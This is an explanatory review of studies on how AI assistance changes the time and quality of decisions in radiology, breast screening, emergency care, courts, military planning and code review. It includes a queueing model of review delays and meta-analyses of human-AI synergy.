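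At the company level, when delays peaked in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from start to finish. That figure fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes were bypassing human review rather than because reviewers had caught up. For pull requests on which a reviewer commented, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

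It is uncertain whether the company lost anything by this. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues say their measures would miss many defects and would not show code gradually becoming harder to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic and had no limit on its AI spending, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound.

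Other developers complain of the same bottleneck. Several posts collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) have titles about longer review queues, although people with a grievance are more likely to post. AI can also speed up reviewing. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. That saving wouldn't be enough to offset a doubled review load.

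### When the person has the right information

Reviewers spend some of their time finding out what they are being asked to decide. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at this problem in *RELIC* while building a system in which teams of coding agents adopt lasting rules for their shared work. A person who joined such a team directly had to work out from the agents' records what was blocked, which evidence was current and who was responsible for a decision.

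The researchers therefore added an AI "secretary". One version helped with the developer's tasks but still showed her most of the agents' activity. A later version summarised the agents' work, passed on the decisions that needed her and supplied evidence when she asked. Four members of the research team who had not helped to build the system tried both versions. With clearer information, the slowest step was people making up their minds.

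This was an informal trial by four of the designers' colleagues, so it suggests a plausible problem but doesn't establish how large it is. A developer can learn from a good summary in ten seconds that the login fix would force every customer to choose a new password, but the summary can't make it easier to decide whether the fix is worth the complaints. Du and colleagues recognise that a summary can also hide a disagreement among the agents that the developer would have wanted to know about.

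They add that a team of agents doesn't necessarily stop while a person thinks, so another agent may act before she has decided. The agents could wait for her, slow down, carry on, or hold back only irreversible actions. For most code, the last option seems best. The agents could finish testing the login fix that afternoon, and she could take until the next morning to decide whether customers should get it.

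## Where the time goes and what the cases have in common

AI did part of the work faster in most of the eight cases, but the decision was not always faster. Few researchers timed a decision from start to finish, so the table's last column gives the basis for each claim about time.

| Case | Who decides | What people hand over | How they settle a disagreement | What happened to time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
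| Delegation experiments | The participant | Cases they feel unsure about | They keep or change their own answer | No clear result | Mostly not studied |
| Radiology | The radiologist | In Sweden, the second reading of most mammograms | She moves part of the way towards the AI's estimate | X-rays took 4% longer each; mammograms needed 44% less reading | Measured |
| Hospital departments | The radiologist | Very little | She rechecks the scan or dismisses the AI's result | Longer per case | Observed and reported, not timed |
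| Companies | Managers | Analysis and routine decisions | Argument, status or a named owner | Faster analysis, slower executive review | Reported |
| Courts | The judge | Nothing | The judge overrides the score | Unknown | Not measured |
| Emergency care | The dispatcher or stroke team | Spotting possible emergencies | They question the caller or open the scan | No change in Copenhagen; 11 minutes faster in Houston | Measured |
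| Military decisions | The commander or president | Drafting options | Staff check the plans; advisers question the AI | Drafting took seconds instead of minutes; advisers might take longer | Drafting measured, advisers' delay predicted |
| Coding agents | The developer, then a reviewer | Most choices about how to write the code | They refuse, interrupt or comment | Twice the output; AI-labelled changes took 20% longer to review | Measured at one company |

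People most readily hand over preparation to AI, such as drafting plans or writing code. They rarely hand over the decision itself when a mistake could kill or jail someone. If one person has the final say, she can end a disagreement by overriding the AI, as a judge can with a risk score. Settling a disagreement is harder for a president's advisers because they also have to persuade each other.

The emergency trials and the software company's records come closest to timing a whole decision cycle. The Air Force timed only the drafting of options, and the X-ray experiment timed only the reading.

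### The five parts of a decision cycle

A decision cycle has five parts, which a mortgage application illustrates:

- **Preparation:** the bank collects the documents and the model computes a score.
- **Waiting:** the file sits until an officer is free or a missing letter arrives.
- **Review:** the officer reads the file and the score.
- **Reconciliation:** she works out what to do if she and the model disagree.
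- **Sign-off:** someone with authority commits the bank.

Preparation shrank most clearly, for Air Force planners, company analysts and software developers. Waiting shrank in Houston and grew at the software company.

Review took less time in the Swedish screening trial but more time for executives, according to McKinsey. Reconciliation took longer at Urbanside. The seven extra seconds in the X-ray experiment include both review and reconciliation. Participants in the photograph experiment skipped both when they delegated a picture. The court studies didn't time hearings, so they don't show whether any part took more or less time. No study timed sign-off separately, though it may be most of what remains of review for a developer who approves 97% of prompts.

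Reading a scan can take up a small part of the time between ordering it and reaching a diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans at a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after. Radiologists took a median of about nine minutes to finalise a report. Some very slow reports raised the mean, but it was still under an hour, so most of the time was spent on something other than reading.

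This AI was meant to shorten the wait by moving suspected clots to the top of the queue, but for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of its alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The comparison is only descriptive, and emergency scans rose from 56% to 75% of the total. If hospitals read emergency scans sooner, that rise could hide a slowdown elsewhere.

### More disagreements and less work in breast screening

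Breast screening is unusual because its records separate review from reconciliation. If the two readers of a mammogram disagree, a third reader decides, a step that screening programmes call arbitration.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past readings to model what would happen if an AI replaced the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%, and the programme would have detected more cancers.

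The totals imply that the researchers counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings. At that rate, the extra arbitrations used up about a fifth of the time saved, and an arbitration would have to take as long as 25 readings to cancel the saving. An organisation can therefore spend much more time resolving disagreements between people and AI and still do less work overall.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations like this can underestimate the number of arbitrations, which depends on how often people and AI disagree in practice. The number can also vary a lot between hospitals. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at another.

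*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested arbitration on data from 50,000 women, with 22 human readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. The AI still reduced the workload. The arbitrators corrected many of its false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with cancer, so arbitration sometimes took time and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

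Settling a disagreement can be quick. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms (12.4% of the total) for an extra look. Readers dealt with about 90% of these at least as fast as they read an ordinary mammogram, which takes about a minute. The extra readings added 6% to the workload and found 11 cancers.

Imperial College London reports that an AI finished its reading in 17.7 minutes on average, while the first human reader took 2.08 days. Most of those two days must have been spent waiting. If a woman's result still needs a human reading, she gains little from the AI finishing two days earlier.

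Chest X-rays show a similar split between easy and difficult cases. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 X-rays, with the AI's results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing, seeing its result cut the average reading time from 13.1 seconds to 10.8. When it flagged something, readings took about 18.5 seconds whether or not the radiologists saw the result. But *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* found that the median reading time at another group of hospitals rose from 14 seconds to 19 after they started using AI. That was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too, but a hospital can't assume that AI will save its radiologists time.

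### How a few long cases make everyone wait

A small increase in working time can cause a much larger increase in waiting. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Cases arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are very long. The standard formula for such a queue is:

mean time from arrival to finished review = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

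Capacity and arrivals are both hourly rates, so the answer is in hours.

| Situation | Cases to review per hour | Capacity per hour | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer busy half the time | 6 | 12 | 10 minutes |
| Reviewer busy 90% of the time | 10.8 | 12 | 50 minutes |
| As many cases as she can handle | 12 | 12 | Grows without limit |
| One case in five needs 15 more minutes | 6 | 7.5 | 40 minutes |
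| 12 cases arrive, but 70% need no review | 3.6 | 12 | About 7 minutes |

A queue forms even when the reviewer has enough time on average, because cases sometimes arrive close together and she can't save her idle minutes for those moments. At exactly 12 arrivals an hour, she never has the spare time to catch up.

In the fourth row, the reviewer disagrees with the AI on one case in five and spends 15 more minutes settling it. That adds three minutes to the average case, raising it from five minutes to eight, so her capacity falls to 7.5 cases an hour. But the mean time from arrival to finish rises by 30 minutes, because cases also wait an average of 27 minutes longer. This extra wait affects every case, including those on which she and the AI agree.

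The deferral rule in the last row shortens the queue, but nobody catches the AI's errors in the cases that skip review. In this example, the AI decides 8.4 cases an hour alone. If it is wrong on 2% of them, one error gets through about every six hours. Reviewers would have missed some of these errors too. If they would have caught half, skipping the review adds about one error every 12 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, since a missed cancer does far more harm than a badly chosen advertisement.

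The seven-minute figure also holds only if the remaining cases are no harder than average, but a good deferral rule sends the reviewer the hard ones. Suppose one in five of the original 12 cases needs the extra 15 minutes, and all of those go to her. Then two-thirds of her 3.6 cases are long ones, her average review takes 15 minutes, and her capacity falls to four cases an hour. The mean time rises from seven minutes to two and a half hours. This is still better than reviewing all 12, which would make the queue grow without limit.

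The formula assumes one reviewer who never takes a break, a steady average rate of arrivals, and enough time for the queue to settle. It also treats the mix of short and long cases as a single exponential distribution. This makes little difference for the fourth row, where a more precise formula gives 39 minutes instead of 40 if reconciliation always takes exactly 15 minutes.

A bigger problem is that people don't work at a fixed speed. The software company's reviewers, for example, checked a smaller share of changes as the load grew. An overloaded organisation may therefore check less instead of building up a longer queue. A manager who looks only at cycle time would think the problem had gone away.

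### Whether people and AI decide better together

Longer decisions may be worthwhile if they are better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers the largest set of experiments on this question from before the spread of generative AI. It includes 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons.

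The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations so they could combine experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. The 0.23 loss compared with the better of the person or the AI alone has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a loss of 0.23 would be 2.3 points.

Combinations gained when people were better than the AI to begin with and lost when the AI was better. One experiment they cite shows both results with the same design and the same AI accuracy:

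| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which is the metaknowledge that participants in the photograph experiment lacked. But the quiz teams gained even though their AI agents were more accurate than they were.

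Combinations of people and AI did worse when the task was to choose among fixed options, but gained 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance, so the average is weak evidence about that approach. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better, and the law may prevent it from using the AI alone. In that case, the improvement over people alone is more useful. That figure may be too high, though, because the researchers found signs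 that journals had favoured studies with large improvements.

Newer AI has not clearly solved the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have been a sign of progress. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two, or 0.20 lower without the most unusual results.

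In the new analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, which fits the X-ray and fact-checking experiments. Explanations were also associated with larger improvements over people alone, unlike in 2024. These patterns are exploratory, since the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may have gone undetected.

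*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that most of the studies had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that studies with this feedback had better results. Someone who uses a tool for years and finds out which of her decisions were wrong could therefore do better than the averages suggest.

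Neither analysis shows whether AI makes decisions faster. The 2024 paper urges researchers to report completion times. The 2026 paper includes them but averages them with measures of accuracy and creative quality.

### Whether different ways of reasoning cause the delay

Designers and users may start from different ideas of what a good decision is. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe six things designers of shared decisions should consider: the setting, ideas about how people decide, the people involved, the AI's abilities, how the people and the AI interact, and how to evaluate the result. They think designers often overlook ideas about how people decide.

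A designer with a *normative* view believes that people should make the optimal choice. One with a *prescriptive* view accepts people's limits and looks for practical ways to help them. One with a *descriptive* view starts from how people really decide, often from experience and intuition. A normative designer might build a lending tool that recommends the best decision and flags any departure from it. A loan officer who relies on experience might prefer to see how similar borrowers' loans turned out. She would then spend time working out what the recommendation means for her case.

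Turchi and colleagues based their framework on workshops and earlier research, and they did not measure how much delay mismatched rationalities cause. Anyone who blames this mismatch for a delay also has to rule out other causes, each of which should have different observable effects.

| Possible cause | Where the delay should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched rationalities | Cases that the person and the AI judge by different aims, evidence or standards | Closing that particular gap |
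| Too little review capacity | All cases, especially at busy times | More reviewers or fewer cases |
| Liability | Cases where the reviewer could take the blame, even if she agrees with the AI | Moving the liability to the organisation |
| Unclear authority | After the review, while people work out who decides | Naming one person to decide |
| Poor tools | Cases where the AI's output is late or hard to check | Giving the same advice in a better form |

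Disagreement by itself takes time. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, it slowed people's second decisions even though they faced no queue or risk of being sued and each clearly had the final say. But the participants and the AI were trying to predict the same thing, so the experiment shows that a conflicting answer slows people down, but not whether a conflicting way of reasoning slows them down more.

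The X-ray experiment also rules out several causes of delay, because the AI slowed the radiologists slightly even though they were reading past cases with no time limit and no patient's care depended on the result. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that the clinical history slowed them too, and a history contains no estimate for radiologists to compare with their own. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to read more information.

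In breast screening, at least some of the disagreement arose because the readers and the AI used different evidence. Readers dismissed more than half of the AI's extra flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used. The researchers suggest letting the AI use them. In this case, the mismatch in evidence is itself a fault in the tool, and a better tool could remove it.

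The clearest evidence that limited review capacity contributes to delays comes from the software company. Delays grew as the number of changes outpaced the number of reviewers, and they fell when more changes skipped human review. Nothing suggests that reviewers had started to agree more with the AI's code. Capacity can't explain all of the delay, though, because AI-labelled changes took longer than other changes by the same author in the same month.

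The lung-clot records are a weak test of whether disagreements slow diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, while the average time to diagnosis hardly changed over the study. The AI flagged only about one scan in ten, so the drop in rejections affected roughly 2% of all scans. Even if each disagreement had added an hour, that drop would have shortened the average by only about a minute.

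Liability could slow people down even when they agree with the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, the risk of losing money slowed participants down before they had seen any advice. Losing 80 cents is far less serious than being sued, but the result shows that fear of a mistake can cause delay without any disagreement. Responsibility may also cause disagreements. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are responsible for a decision feel they must contribute something, and that just approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them. In the records, an override made for that reason would look like a difference in reasoning.

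Liability can also create a shortage of reviewers. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, regulators and medical insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover AI that reads scans alone, so a person has to read every scan, even when the AI's confidence is high. None of the eight cases compares the same decision with and without liability, so liability's share of the delay is unknown.

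There is even less evidence about unclear authority, because nobody has published figures on the benefit of One NZ's named owners. The president's advisers and the banks' data scientists might well argue about whose analysis should count, but nobody has timed such arguments. In Copenhagen, where the dispatcher clearly had the final say, the alerts did not slow her down. This is consistent with clear authority keeping disagreements short, but showing that it does would require a comparison with a less clear arrangement.

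Tools are easier to test because researchers can change the display and keep the advice the same. The eye doctors worked faster when the AI's verdict came with boxes around suspicious areas. But at Urbanside, radiologists had opaque tools, heavy workloads and frequent disagreements all at once, so the study can't separate their effects.

A bank could test the claim about reasoning directly by collecting loan applications on which the officer and the model disagree. For each one, it would record whether they differed over aims, evidence or what counts as a good reason. It would time the officer's work separately from the file's waiting time, and keep her workload, authority and software the same throughout. If disputes about whether illness excuses a late payment take no longer to settle than disputes about a missing payslip, the kind of reasoning matters less than the claim assumes.
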